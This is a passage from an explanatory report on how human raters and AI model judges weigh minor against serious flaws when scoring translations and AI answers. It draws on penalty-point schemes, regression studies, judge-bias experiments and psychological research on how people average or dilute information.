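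Both papers warn against scoring very short samples. Lommel and colleagues say that a sample under about 250 words can't give a reliable score unless it covers the entire text. Many AI answers are that short, but raters normally read the whole answer, so they aren't judging a long document from a small sample.

### Passing, failing and critical errors

Translation buyers often need a pass-or-fail decision more than a score. *Preliminary Stage* reports that a draft ASTM standard requires every evaluation scheme to include a way of deciding whether a translation passes. The simplest way is to set a limit on the weighted sum. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* describes the American Translators Association's certification exam, which fails anyone who scores more than 18 penalty points. Under such a limit, a candidate can fail through small errors alone.

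A limit on penalty points can also act as a veto, even if no rule states one. Lommel and colleagues give an example in which a client accepts 10 penalty points per thousand words. One critical error adds 25 points, so it fails any text shorter than 2,500 words, however good the rest is. In a longer text, the same error could pass. A logarithmic limit is much stricter for long texts. With the example curve from Gladkoff and colleagues, the limit would reach 25 points only at about 300,000 words, compared with 5,000 words for a straight line through the same 1,000-word limit. One critical error would therefore fail any document of ordinary length, though nobody surveyed readers about texts as long as 300,000 words.

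Lommel and colleagues report that many quality systems have an explicit veto, under which a single critical error automatically fails a translation. Their definition of "critical" helps to justify this, since it covers errors that make the entire content unfit for its purpose or risk serious physical, financial or reputational harm. Good spelling elsewhere can't make up for an error that makes a text unusable. The European Parliament defines a critical error in much the same way but gives it a finite penalty, so thirty minor errors count as much as one critical error in its weighted sum.

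ISO 5060, the international standard for evaluating translations (*Translation services*, 2024), covers both how to convert penalty points into a quality rating and how to identify critical errors. According to *What is ISO 5060* (2024), a guide from ATC, a British association of translation companies, the provider and the client can define what counts as critical.

That agreement matters most under a veto, because one label then decides the outcome. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, relabeling the wrong notice period from major to critical adds 20 points to B's penalty, but B could still beat an answer with enough minor flaws. Under a veto, B would fail however many minor flaws the other answer had. A translation company and its client can agree beforehand that any wrong deadline is critical. Without a similar instruction, one rater might fail B outright while another, using the same rule, prefers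 it to A.

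## The weights people and model judges apply in practice

Raters of AI answers rarely use a formula, so researchers have to infer the weights from the raters' judgments. These weights differ a lot between studies. In one translation study, a major error lowered annotators' scores about as much as five minor ones. In an experiment with chatbot answers, crowd workers barely distinguished minor factual errors from major ones.

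### How regression recovers weights

Suppose a rater has scored several hundred lease summaries from 0 to 100, and someone has counted the minor flaws (n₁) and major flaws (n₂) in each one. Linear regression finds the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ that bring this formula closest to the rater's scores:

score = b₀ − b₁n₁ − b₂n₂

b₀ estimates the score of a flawless summary. One more minor flaw lowers the score by b₁ points if the number of major flaws stays the same, and one more major flaw lowers it by b₂ points. If b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 20, one major flaw lowers the score as much as five minor flaws.

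When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, researchers use logistic regression. They describe each pair by how the answers differ, then estimate how much each difference changes the chance that the first answer wins:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)))

For example, d₁ could be 1 if the first answer has fewer minor flaws, −1 if it has more, and 0 if the numbers are equal. The weight a₁ measures how much this matters. If a₁ is 0, having fewer minor flaws doesn't help, and an otherwise equal answer still has a 50% chance of being preferred.

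Both kinds of regression describe a pattern in the judgments, which may not be how the raters decided. If answers with typos also tend to contain false statements, and nobody has counted the false statements, the regression will attribute some of the false statements' effect to the typos. The weights also depend on how annotators label errors. If an annotator labels trivial errors as major, major errors will seem to matter less to raters than they do.

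### Minor and major errors in translation

Kocmi and colleagues used their ESA data to estimate how much more a major error counts than a minor one. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried a range of weights for a major error, and calculated a score for each segment from its marked errors. The calculated scores correlated best with the annotators' own scores when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. The annotators may have learned a similar ratio from the tutorial.

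The number of major errors has a correlation of −0.52 with the score, and the number of minor errors has a correlation of −0.20. The ratio of these correlations isn't the exchange rate, because a correlation also depends on how much each count varies. Taken alone, the major count accounts for only about 27% of the variation in scores and the minor count for only 4%. Because minor errors explain so little, the data may not give a very precise estimate of their weight, and Kocmi and colleagues give no margin of error for the 4.8.

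The scores also contain information that the marked errors lack. Kocmi and colleagues compared both with the MQM scores from the earlier WMT campaign, which they treated as the gold standard. The annotators' own scores agreed better with the MQM scores (a rank correlation of 0.227) than scores calculated from the errors they marked (0.170). A second group of annotators showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

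That second group also shows that the number of points an error takes off the score can vary between groups. The first group, bilingual speakers, marked 0.45 errors per segment and gave an average score of 81.8. The second, professional translators, marked 1.00 errors per segment in the same translations but gave a slightly higher average of 84.5. About a third of the errors were major in both groups. Either the translators were more forgiving, or they marked smaller errors that the first group had let pass. So even if both groups had the same exchange rate, the points lost per error in one group could not be applied to the other.

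The attention check with random words is a small experiment, so it provides stronger evidence about how raters weigh serious errors. The average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, and since the rest of each translation stayed the same, the random words must have caused the drop. However, nonsense in the middle of a sentence is much easier to spot than a wrong notice period. Kocmi and colleagues also didn't plant any minor errors, so the experiment can't show how many minor errors raters would treat as equal to one serious error.

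### Minor and severe factual errors in AI answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, applied logistic regression to about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on properties such as politeness and clarity, and listed each answer's factual errors, contradictions of the user's question, wrong calculations and faulty code. It labeled an error minor if the error had little or no effect on the answer's overall correctness, moderate if it affected overall correctness, and severe if it made the answer totally wrong.

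Li and colleagues then used the regression to estimate how often a judge would prefer the answer with fewer errors of one severity if the two answers were otherwise equal. They did this for the website's users and for 32 AI models.

| Answer with fewer | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |
| Moderate errors | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
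| Severe errors | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |

Having fewer minor errors made almost no difference to any judge, human or model. Severe errors affected people's judgments, but much less than GPT-4-Turbo's. When the results are converted back into regression weights, a severe error counted about five times as much as a moderate one for people (0.53 against 0.10) and nearly four times as much for GPT-4-Turbo (1.16 against 0.32). So people did distinguish between moderate and severe errors, but all their weights were small.

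One reason may be that people choose less consistently. A judge who often chooses haphazardly will have small weights for everything, and the fitted models predicted 78% of people's choices and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's. The human votes also came from many users with different tastes, whereas GPT-4-Turbo is a single judge.

The result for minor errors is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to ignore small grammar and spelling mistakes and to avoid nitpicking, so it wouldn't have counted most of answer A's flaws in the lease example. It found only 0.23 minor errors per answer, compared with about 0.6 moderate and 0.6 severe ones. The regression also assumed that most weights were close to zero, which affects an estimate most when there is little data.

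The method can't show how errors accumulate, because it records only which answer has fewer errors of each severity. In one example, a user asked for a day's itinerary in Paris with no museums and preferably vegan meals. GPT-4-Turbo found one moderate error in the first answer, and one severe, four moderate and one minor error in the second. The user preferred the first. The regression would have recorded the same value for moderate errors if the second answer had contained two or twenty of them.

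The users also never saw the severity labels and may not have agreed with them. When four of the paper's authors checked a sample, they accepted 160 of the 188 errors GPT-4-Turbo had listed. GPT-4-Turbo had an advantage in this comparison because it supplied the labels as well as some of the judgments. An error it could recognize was more likely both to appear in the list and to influence its choice.

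Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided some of these problems by deciding in advance which errors each answer would contain. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, either correctly or with particular kinds of errors, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. They then had 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, and two 2023 models (GPT-4 and Claude-1) compare the answers in pairs.

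Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The ratings start at 1,000, and an answer with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. These are the ratings for answers of about 100 words:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
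| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

For the crowd workers, answers with several minor errors scored only seven points higher than answers with several major ones, which corresponds to winning 51% of the time. The gap was 132 points (68%) for the experts and 345 points (88%) for GPT-4.

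Minor errors did matter here, at least when there were several. In the experts' ratings, one minor error lowered an answer's score by 25 points, about three lowered it by 138, and about three major errors lowered it by 270. In GPT-4's ratings, the same errors lowered it by 67, 276 and 621 points. A major error therefore seems to have lowered both sets of ratings about twice as much as a minor one, well below the ratio of 4.8 in the translation data.

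The two ratios aren't really comparable, because Wu and Aji's minor errors were mostly invented names and incorrect numbers. By that definition, the wrong notice period in the lease summary would be minor. Some of their major errors were absurd, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Elo points also measure how often an answer wins, not how much better or worse it seems.

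None of the answers was designed to contain exactly one major error, so the experiment can't show how many minor errors would count as much as a major one. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of those, so a 25-point gap in their ratings could easily be due to chance.

### Factual errors compared with other faults

A rater choosing between two answers has to weigh different kinds of flaws as well as different severities. The experts in Wu and Aji's study took off only 54 points for grammatical errors, far less than for several major factual errors. GPT-4 instead rated ungrammatical answers 90 points below answers with several major factual errors, so it would usually have preferred a badly wrong answer in good English to a correct one in poor English. The crowd workers rated the two kinds of answer almost equally.

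The crowd workers rated a correct answer of about 50 words 121 points lower than one of about 100 words, nearly twice the penalty they gave for several major factual errors. The experts also took off more than 130 points for brevity, but about twice that for the factual errors.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared a wider range of faults. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error, answering only yes or no. Another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

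Hosking and colleagues then used Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks weights and sets the smallest to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the information in the request had much smaller weights. This ranking makes some sense, since a refusal leaves the user with nothing, while an answer with one wrong fact may still be useful.

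Because the workers answered only yes or no, a slightly wrong date counted as much as an invented event. The weight for factual errors is an average over trivial and serious ones, so a low weight doesn't show that people forgave the serious ones. A zero weight doesn't necessarily mean that people ignored an error, because Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors most, and some of the error types with zero weight, including harmful content, appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. Hosking and colleagues expect harmfulness and poor grammar to matter where they are more common.

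### Unnoticed or underweighted

All these weights have the same ambiguity. A factual error may have a low weight because raters think it unimportant or because they don't notice it. In a simple model, the two are multiplied:

average cost of an error = chance of noticing it × cost once noticed

If raters deduct 5 points for a wrong notice period but only one in five spots it, the average deduction is 1 point, the same as for a typo that every rater spots and considers trivial. The regression gives both flaws a weight of 1. But a critique that pointed out the wrong notice period would only help raters spot it, not change how serious they consider it.

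Crowd workers miss many factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had them check another 1,500 texts and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary texts, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of their sample. The crowd workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. People who were asked only for an overall rating had not, and probably noticed even fewer errors.

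The gap was wider when the text sounded confident. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either assertively or cautiously. The crowd workers reported errors in 2.2% of the assertive texts, and the researchers in 24.6%. For the cautious texts, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Raters are likely to miss an error like the one in Answer B, which reads well and gives the wrong notice period without hesitation.

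Wu and Aji reran their comparisons, asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Their data allow a more direct test of whether crowd workers missed the major errors or noticed them but thought them unimportant. Workers who had noticed them should have penalized them when asked only about accuracy. But in the crowd workers' comparisons, answers with several minor errors scored 1036 for accuracy and answers with several major ones scored 1030. The experts separated them more clearly, at 1044 and 963.

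This suggests that the crowd workers mostly hadn't noticed the errors, but their general impression of an answer also seems to have influenced how they rated its accuracy. They rated short, correct answers at 963 for accuracy, well below long answers full of major errors.

GPT-4's problem, by contrast, was at least partly how it weighed errors, since it could evidently tell which answers were less accurate. When asked only about accuracy, it rated answers with several major factual errors at 794 and ungrammatical ones at 1018, yet in its overall judgments it put the ungrammatical answers last. Wu and Aji also found cases where GPT-4 mentioned a long answer's factual errors in its explanation but still preferred that answer to a short, correct one.

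The task probably also affects what people notice. For summaries, translations and similar language tasks, Li and colleagues found that having fewer severe errors increased people's preference for an answer more than any other property. For code, novelty, rich information and length all mattered more. Many users probably voted without running the code, since few people would say that novelty matters more than whether code works.

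Asking raters to look for errors might make them weigh errors more heavily. Hosking and colleagues also asked the workers who had checked for errors to rate overall quality, and these ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's did. The researchers attribute this to priming. But the correlation would have been stronger even without priming, because the same people supplied both the error reports and the ratings, and a person's rating reflects the errors that person noticed.

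Raters' overall judgment of an answer can also affect the errors they report. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the question. Workers still reported more factual errors in these answers than in answers to the right question. The same tendency could inflate the weights estimated from ESA data.

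### When weights change with the rest of the answer

Most of these regressions assume that a flaw has the same effect whatever else is in the answer. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) shows that this assumption can give misleading weights. Suppose a rater accepts an answer only if it is both accurate and clear. This rule treats the two qualities identically. Now take 100 answers, of which 50 have both qualities, 30 are accurate but unclear, 10 are clear but inaccurate, and 10 have neither. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, linear regression gives clarity a weight of 0.79 and accuracy only 0.53. An analyst who didn't know the rule would conclude that the rater cared more about clarity, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of answers.

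Kitch and Shah's alternative to a weighted sum assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall judgment. It can therefore detect thresholds, vetoes and interactions between criteria, and it moves closer to a weighted sum if that predicts new judgments better.

Reviewers for the 2026 ICLR conference scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. Across 75,859 of these reviews, a plain weighted sum of the scores predicted the overall rating worse than any other model tested. When a paper's other scores were 1 or 2, raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating. When the others were 3 or 4, it added about 1.2. So a one-point lower score on one criterion lowered the rating about three times as much in a strong paper as in a weak one. Some of this difference may be because weak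 papers are already near the bottom of the scale, where ratings have little room to fall.

Hotel reviews on Tripadvisor followed a different pattern. With the other criteria at three stars, raising the service score from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five made almost none. One very bad aspect could therefore lower the rating of an average stay much more than an excellent one could raise it. Compared with linear regression, Kitch and Shah's method cut the error in estimating how travelers combine criteria by 69%, but it cut the error in predicting their ratings by only 12% because individual ratings vary so much. A weighted sum can thus predict ratings fairly well even if people don't combine criteria that way.

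Reviewers also differ in how they combine the same criterion scores into an overall rating. Using a simplified model of ICLR's decisions, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the scores the way reviewers do collectively. These scores are for broad qualities, not labeled flaws, but the estimate gives some idea of how much can depend on the way an individual rater combines them.

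### Model judges since 2024

Kitch and Shah also compared human reviews from ICLR 2024 with reviews of the same papers by two models from that year. For the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's overall ratings typically differed from the usual human rating by about one point on the ten-point scale, and Llama 3.1 70B's by more than two. GPT-4o combined the scores much more consistently than the human reviewers, who have their own preferences, but Llama was only slightly more consistent than they were. A single model therefore won't necessarily combine scores the same way every time.

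*JudgeProfile* (2026) tested newer judges and estimated how much weight each one gives to 87 attributes of an answer. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The preferences that the judges were meant to match also differed between datasets. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so there may be no single correct set of weights for a judge to learn.

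*JudgeProfile* also helps separate how a judge assesses individual attributes from how it weighs them. A small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, matched 63.8% of the reference preferences. The researchers then kept its judgments of 12 attributes but combined them using weights fitted to the reference data, which raised the figure to 69.2%. Since the judgments themselves hadn't changed, some of the judge's mistakes must have come from how it combined them. The new weights removed only a small part of the disagreement.

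Recent studies of writing assessment differ on whether models are stricter than people about small language errors. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* compared a Qwen model with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. The human raters tolerated minor errors and put more weight on content and visual presentation, while Qwen gave higher ratings for accurate grammar and sophisticated language. Advanced vocabulary could also offset grammar and spelling errors in Qwen's ratings, as in a weighted sum.

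*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for an AI system that scores written answers in tests of judgment. Spelling errors didn't noticeably affect its scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, whereas earlier studies had found that they affected human raters' scores a lot. The purpose of the tests may explain much of this, since grammar is part of what an English essay is meant to demonstrate but has little to do with whether someone would handle a problem at work sensibly. How much a model penalizes typos in one task is therefore a poor guide to how much it will penalize them in another.

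The form in which a judge sees the evidence can also affect its scores. In the image-description experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o gave descriptions with a wrong age an average of about 46 out of 100 when it saw the image and 78 when it had only text. The students' average barely changed, from 53 to 51.

When a model gives several scores at once, a general impression can influence all of them, as it did with the crowd workers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect when a model scored several aspects of an essay in one response. Asking about each aspect separately halved it. Wu and Aji had seen something similar in GPT-4, which ranked accuracy less well when it also had to judge helpfulness and language in the same response. Weights estimated from such scores may partly reflect the general impression.

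The estimates can also go out of date quickly. In the essay study, upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by as much as 13% of the scale. Two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, so a high correlation doesn't show that a judge deducts as many points for a flaw as people do.

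## Whether minor flaws add to a serious one or dilute it

Answers B and C both give the wrong notice period, but C also has six trivial flaws. Raters who add up flaws will judge C worse. Raters who average them may judge C better, because the trivial flaws lower the average severity. Psychologists call this dilution and have found it in judgments of people, products, penalties and drugs. No experiments appear to have tested for it in ratings of AI answers.

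### Anderson's test

Norman Anderson, an American psychologist, developed information integration theory to describe how people combine several pieces of information into one judgment. In the averaging version, each piece has a value s (how good or bad it seems) and a weight w (how much it matters). The person also starts with an initial impression, which has its own value s₀ and weight w₀:

judgment = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

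When raters average flaws, a second serious flaw still makes the judgment worse because the average includes their initial impression. Without it, two equally serious flaws would have the same average as one. Suppose a typo has a badness of 1, the wrong notice period has a badness of 5, and every flaw has a weight of 1. A rater expects a flawless answer (s₀ = 0) and gives that expectation a weight of 1. One serious flaw then produces a judgment of 2.5, and two produce 3.3. But C, with one serious flaw and six minor ones, gets 1.4, which is better than B's 2.5.

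Researchers can test whether people add or average flaws by pairing a mildly bad item with a very bad one. The mild item makes the overall judgment worse if people add, but less severe if they average, because averaging pulls the judgment toward the value of each new item. Anderson ran this test in the 1960s by having people judge a person from a list of adjectives, and the results favored averaging. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) describes later work that found the same pattern for products. In one study, consumers rated an excellent bed more highly on its own than together with a moderately good chest.

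Simple adding can't explain dilution, but a rater who judges C to be worse than B may still be averaging. If the rater in the example gives the initial impression a weight of 9, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.7. The average is now so favorable that even a typo is worse than it, so each typo makes the judgment less favorable.

If raters average, a minor flaw should dilute a serious one mainly when they judge how bad a set of flaws is. Most of a typical AI answer is fine, though, and a rater who judges the whole answer will average in the good parts too. In that case, adding a minor flaw may lower the rating further.

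### Side effects in drug advertisements

The experiments closest to the choice between B and C are about medicines. Drug advertisements in the United States list serious side effects, such as suicidal thoughts, alongside minor ones, such as a dry mouth. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) showed some people only the serious side effects and others both kinds. Everyone rated the severity of the drug's side effects from 1 to 7.

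| Drug and format | People | Serious only | Serious and minor | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (an invented drug), short text | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

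The longer list seemed less severe in every experiment. Pooling these experiments with one more gave a small effect, with d = 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37), where d is the difference between the two groups divided by the spread of individual ratings. If one person saw only the serious side effects and another saw both the serious and minor ones, the first would give the higher severity rating about 58% of the time.

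Distraction doesn't seem to explain the dilution. In the Cymbalta experiment, the two recordings differed by only three seconds, in which the narrator mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version remembered more of the serious side effects (3.2 against 2.8 on average). In a separate study with 200 people, putting the minor side effects before or after the serious ones made no clear difference.

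A third group in the Xylopinol experiment saw all the side effects, with the serious ones in large, bold red type. Its average was 5.84, almost the same as that of the group that saw only the serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that the emphasis prevented the dilution by leading people to give the serious items more weight. They may be right, but no group saw the serious side effects alone in red, so the red type may simply have made them more alarming. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* offers some support for this simpler explanation, because people in that experiment judged an acid reflux drug's side effects to be more serious when the website displayed its risks more prominently. The Xylopinol groups, at about 200 people each, were also too small to show that the dilution had vanished, and as much as half of it could have remained.

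Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments are good evidence that minor items make a list of harms look milder, but much weaker evidence that they improve the judgment of the whole drug, which matters more for a rater. Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked how likely people would be to buy the drug, how effective it seemed and how much it should cost, and combined the answers into a measure of attractiveness. They report that in three of the five experiments, adding minor side effects had no direct effect on this measure, only an indirect one estimated from the link between severity ratings and attractiveness. But people who dislike a drug for some other reason may also rate its side effects as more severe, so this link doesn't prove that the longer list made the drugs more attractive.

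It is also unclear which comparison between lease summaries these experiments resemble. Many people assume that almost any drug can cause a headache, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. If participants assumed this, they would have taken the two lists to describe much the same drug. The closer parallel would then be two critiques of answer C, one listing all seven flaws and the other only the wrong notice period.

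### The presenter's paradox

Weaver and colleagues argue that people who put a list together expect others to add up its items, while the people who judge the list average them. They call this mismatch the presenter's paradox. Most of their seven studies used attractive items, but in one, 112 students rated the severity of a penalty for littering from 1 to 7. A $750 fine averaged 5.83, while the same fine plus two hours of community service averaged 5.22. The difference (d of about 0.44) is somewhat larger than in the drug experiments. Yet 25 of 29 government employees chose the fine plus community service when asked which penalty they would recommend to curb littering.

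An AI or person writing a critique is in a similar position to those employees. A critic may include every minor flaw, hoping to strengthen the case against the answer, and end up making the serious flaw seem less important.

Some of the other studies had very small samples. In one, 42 people said how much they would pay for an iPod and cover, with or without a free music download. The average was $242 without the download and $177 with it. A free download is unlikely to reduce what people would pay by $65, so even if it does reduce it, the size of the difference is probably partly due to chance.

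How people read the items also seemed to matter. In another study, 45 students imagined winning a scholarship of $1,750, with or without an extra $15 for textbooks. Among students asked to form a general impression, the extra $15 lowered average happiness from 6.00 to 4.85 out of 7. Among those asked to memorize each component, the average went from 6.44 to 6.69, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only about 11 people per group, the study tentatively suggests that people average the items less when they attend to each one separately. Annotators who use ESA have to do something like this, because they mark each error before they choose a score.

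### Judging one item alone or two side by side

In most of these studies, the people who chose packages saw both options, while the people who judged them saw only one. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, ran three experiments that separated people's role from the number of options they saw. People in both roles preferred the larger package when they saw the options side by side. When they saw only one, they were largely indifferent to whether it included the extra item. Krüger and colleagues suggest that a side-by-side comparison draws attention to the extra item because it is the only difference between the packages.

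Their results challenge both the explanation based on roles and the evidence for averaging. If people who see one package are largely indifferent to the extra item, it does little harm, and the averaging that Weaver and colleagues found in this situation may be weaker than their studies suggest. The drug experiments are less affected because they had larger samples, used harms instead of benefits, and repeatedly found dilution among people who saw only one version.

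Seeing both options may not always prevent averaging. In the last of the original studies, 102 people imagined applying for a job as a film director with a five-star film and a three-star film to their name. They predicted how favorably an employer would rate a portfolio with only the better film and one with both. Those who considered the better film first expected the second film to help, while those who considered both films first expected it to hurt. (In the preprint, one of the averages is 7.06 on a scale that supposedly ends at 7, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

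For the lease summaries, these studies suggest that C should lose to B when a rater sees them together, since the six trivial flaws are the only difference. If raters score them separately, the trivial flaws may have little effect or even help C. A company could therefore get a different ranking of the same two answers by changing whether raters see them together or separately.

In the experiments by Krüger and colleagues, one package contained everything in the other. Two AI answers to the same question are usually harder to compare because they differ in content, structure and length as well as in their flaws. A rater may form a general impression of each and compare those, so showing the answers side by side may reduce dilution less than it does for product packages.

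### Whether several crimes add up

Criminologists faced a similar problem in measuring the seriousness of crimes that involve several harmful acts. *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries* (Pease, Ireson and Thorpe, 1975) reports that Sellin and Wolfgang had various groups rate the seriousness of 141 offenses numerically in the early 1960s. Their scale then added up the values of the separate acts in a crime, much as MQM adds up errors. Wagner and Pease criticized the assumption that seriousness can be added in this way in 1978.

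In *Describing Probation Populations*, Gottfredson (1981) summarizes his studies with Young and Laufer and concludes that the scores are "certainly not additive". People judged thefts and robberies more serious when the offender took more money, but the amount made less difference for robberies. It made no difference if the crime involved a rape or a death. Gottfredson speculates that the confrontation in a robbery overrides the loss of money.

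A lesser harm counted for less when the main harm was worse, but it never made the crime seem less serious, so this pattern fits neither simple adding nor dilution. If raters treated flaws this way, they would judge C equal to B or slightly worse. Kitch and Shah found a similar pattern in conference reviews, where a lower score on one criterion reduced the overall rating less for papers that were already weak on the others.

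Gottfredson also found that people fill in consequences that a description leaves out. When no amount was given, they seem to have assumed a loss of about $150 for a simple theft and about $50 for a street robbery. Similarly, a rater who reads that a summary gives the wrong notice period may imagine the tenant owing extra rent. If the critique then lists the extra rent as a separate flaw, a formula would count it again, but a rater who had already assumed it may not.

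Gottfredson's own system scores a crime separately on up to six dimensions, such as bodily harm and property loss, and does not add the scores into a total. If two acts fall under the same dimension, only the more serious one counts. Separate scores work for describing crimes, but a rater choosing between two answers still needs some way to combine them.

A judge sentencing someone for several offenses has to decide on a total penalty. *Sentencing Multiple- Versus Single-Offence Cases* (Dhami, 2021) explains that many common-law countries reject simply adding up the sentences, partly because a series of lesser offenses could then bring a harsher penalty than a single grave one. This resembles the worry that enough typos in an AI's answer could outweigh a false statement. The guideline for England and Wales calls for a total sentence that is "just and proportionate" to all the offending.

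Dhami analyzed sentences that courts in England and Wales passed in early 2015. About half the cases involved more than one offense. After accounting for factors such as the seriousness of the main offense and guilty pleas, she found that having several offenses didn't significantly predict whether offenders went to prison or for how long. The judges may have counted only the worst offense, but the data covered only the sentence for the main offense, so any extra time for the others wouldn't appear. The judges were also following a guideline, so we can't tell from their sentences how they would have combined the offenses without one.

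### How much one red light counts

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad information more weight than good information. In an extreme form, one bad piece of information would decide the judgment, however good the rest was. Food labels in the United Kingdom offer a way to test this because many show a red, amber or green light each for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. The colors work much like severity labels, since red means the food is high in a nutrient most people should limit.

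Scarborough, Matthews and colleagues (*Reds are more important than greens*, 2015) showed 183 supermarket shoppers pairs of traffic-light labels and asked which food was healthier. Across 3,321 comparisons, having more red lights than the other food divided a food's odds of being chosen by 11.4, while having more green lights multiplied them by 6.1. Two earlier experiments, one in the UK and one with German students, also found that a change from red to amber mattered more than a change from amber to green.

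Scarborough and colleagues then looked for the set of weights that best matched the choices. They fixed a red light at 0 and a green light at 0.25, and found that an amber light fitted best at 0.15. Compared with green, an amber light lowers the score by 0.10 and a red light by 0.25, so one red light counts as much as two and a half amber ones. A food with a red light can still outscore one without any. On this scale, one red and three green lights score 0.75, while four amber lights score 0.60.

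The study can't rule out that some shoppers use a veto, because the scale assumes that the lights add up. It also can't distinguish adding from averaging. Every label has four lights, so the average is a quarter of the sum and ranks the foods in the same order. Separating the two rules would have required labels with different numbers of lights.

Some researchers have nevertheless used this kind of evidence to justify a veto. *Evaluation of energy density and levels of fat, sugar, and salt* classifies a food as unhealthy if it has even one red light, partly because UK consumers avoid red lights more readily than they choose green ones. The rule may be sensible for public health, but it is stricter than those consumers' own choices.

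Dilution is also compatible with a strong negativity bias, which Anderson's formula can represent by giving a bad item a larger weight. Suppose the rater who started with a weak expectation of a flawless answer gives the wrong notice period a weight of 10 and each typo a weight of 1. The judgment is then 4.5 for B and 3.3 for C, so the typos still help. If the wrong notice period has a weight of 100, the judgments are 4.95 and 4.73. As the serious flaw gains weight, the dilution shrinks until it would be hard to detect.

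### From shoppers to trained raters

Trained raters differ from these participants in ways that should reduce dilution. Most participants gave a quick impression of a single item, without examples or a scoring guide. A rater may have to mark each flaw, compare two answers and follow instructions about which flaws matter. If the critique also marks the wrong notice period as critical, the label may work like the red type in the drug experiment. But none of the experiments used "minor" and "critical" as labels, and a word in a list may be easier to overlook than large red letters.

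Raters who work fast may behave more like the participants in these studies. If they have no severity labels and give each answer one score, they may rely on a general impression, and Weaver and colleagues found the most averaging when people did that. Expertise alone may not prevent this. The government employees in the littering study chose a penalty rather than judging one, so the study doesn't show whether professional experience makes people less prone to dilution.

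Even if dilution carried over in full to ratings of AI answers, it would probably be modest. Adding minor side effects lowered the severity ratings by 0.19 to 0.41 points on the seven-point scale, or about 3 to 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In Kocmi and colleagues' attention check, random words lowered the average translation score by 27 points. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things. It suggests that a few minor flaws might soften a rater's view of a serious one but are unlikely to cancel it out.

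The drug and littering experiments also listed the serious item, whereas a rater without a critique has to find it. Typos could draw attention away from the wrong notice period, or they could make the rater suspicious enough to check the lease. Either effect might be larger than dilution. An experiment could isolate dilution by telling every rater about the wrong notice period and randomly varying only whether the answer also contains the six minor flaws. Some raters would need to score one answer alone and others to compare B and C, since the two formats may give opposite results.

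## How flaws flagged by an AI change a rater's score

When an AI points out flaws in an answer, raters mark more flaws and give lower scores. At least part of the drop comes from real flaws raters would otherwise have missed. It is much less clear whether they also weigh a flaw differently because an AI flagged it or called it major.

### Errors marked in advance

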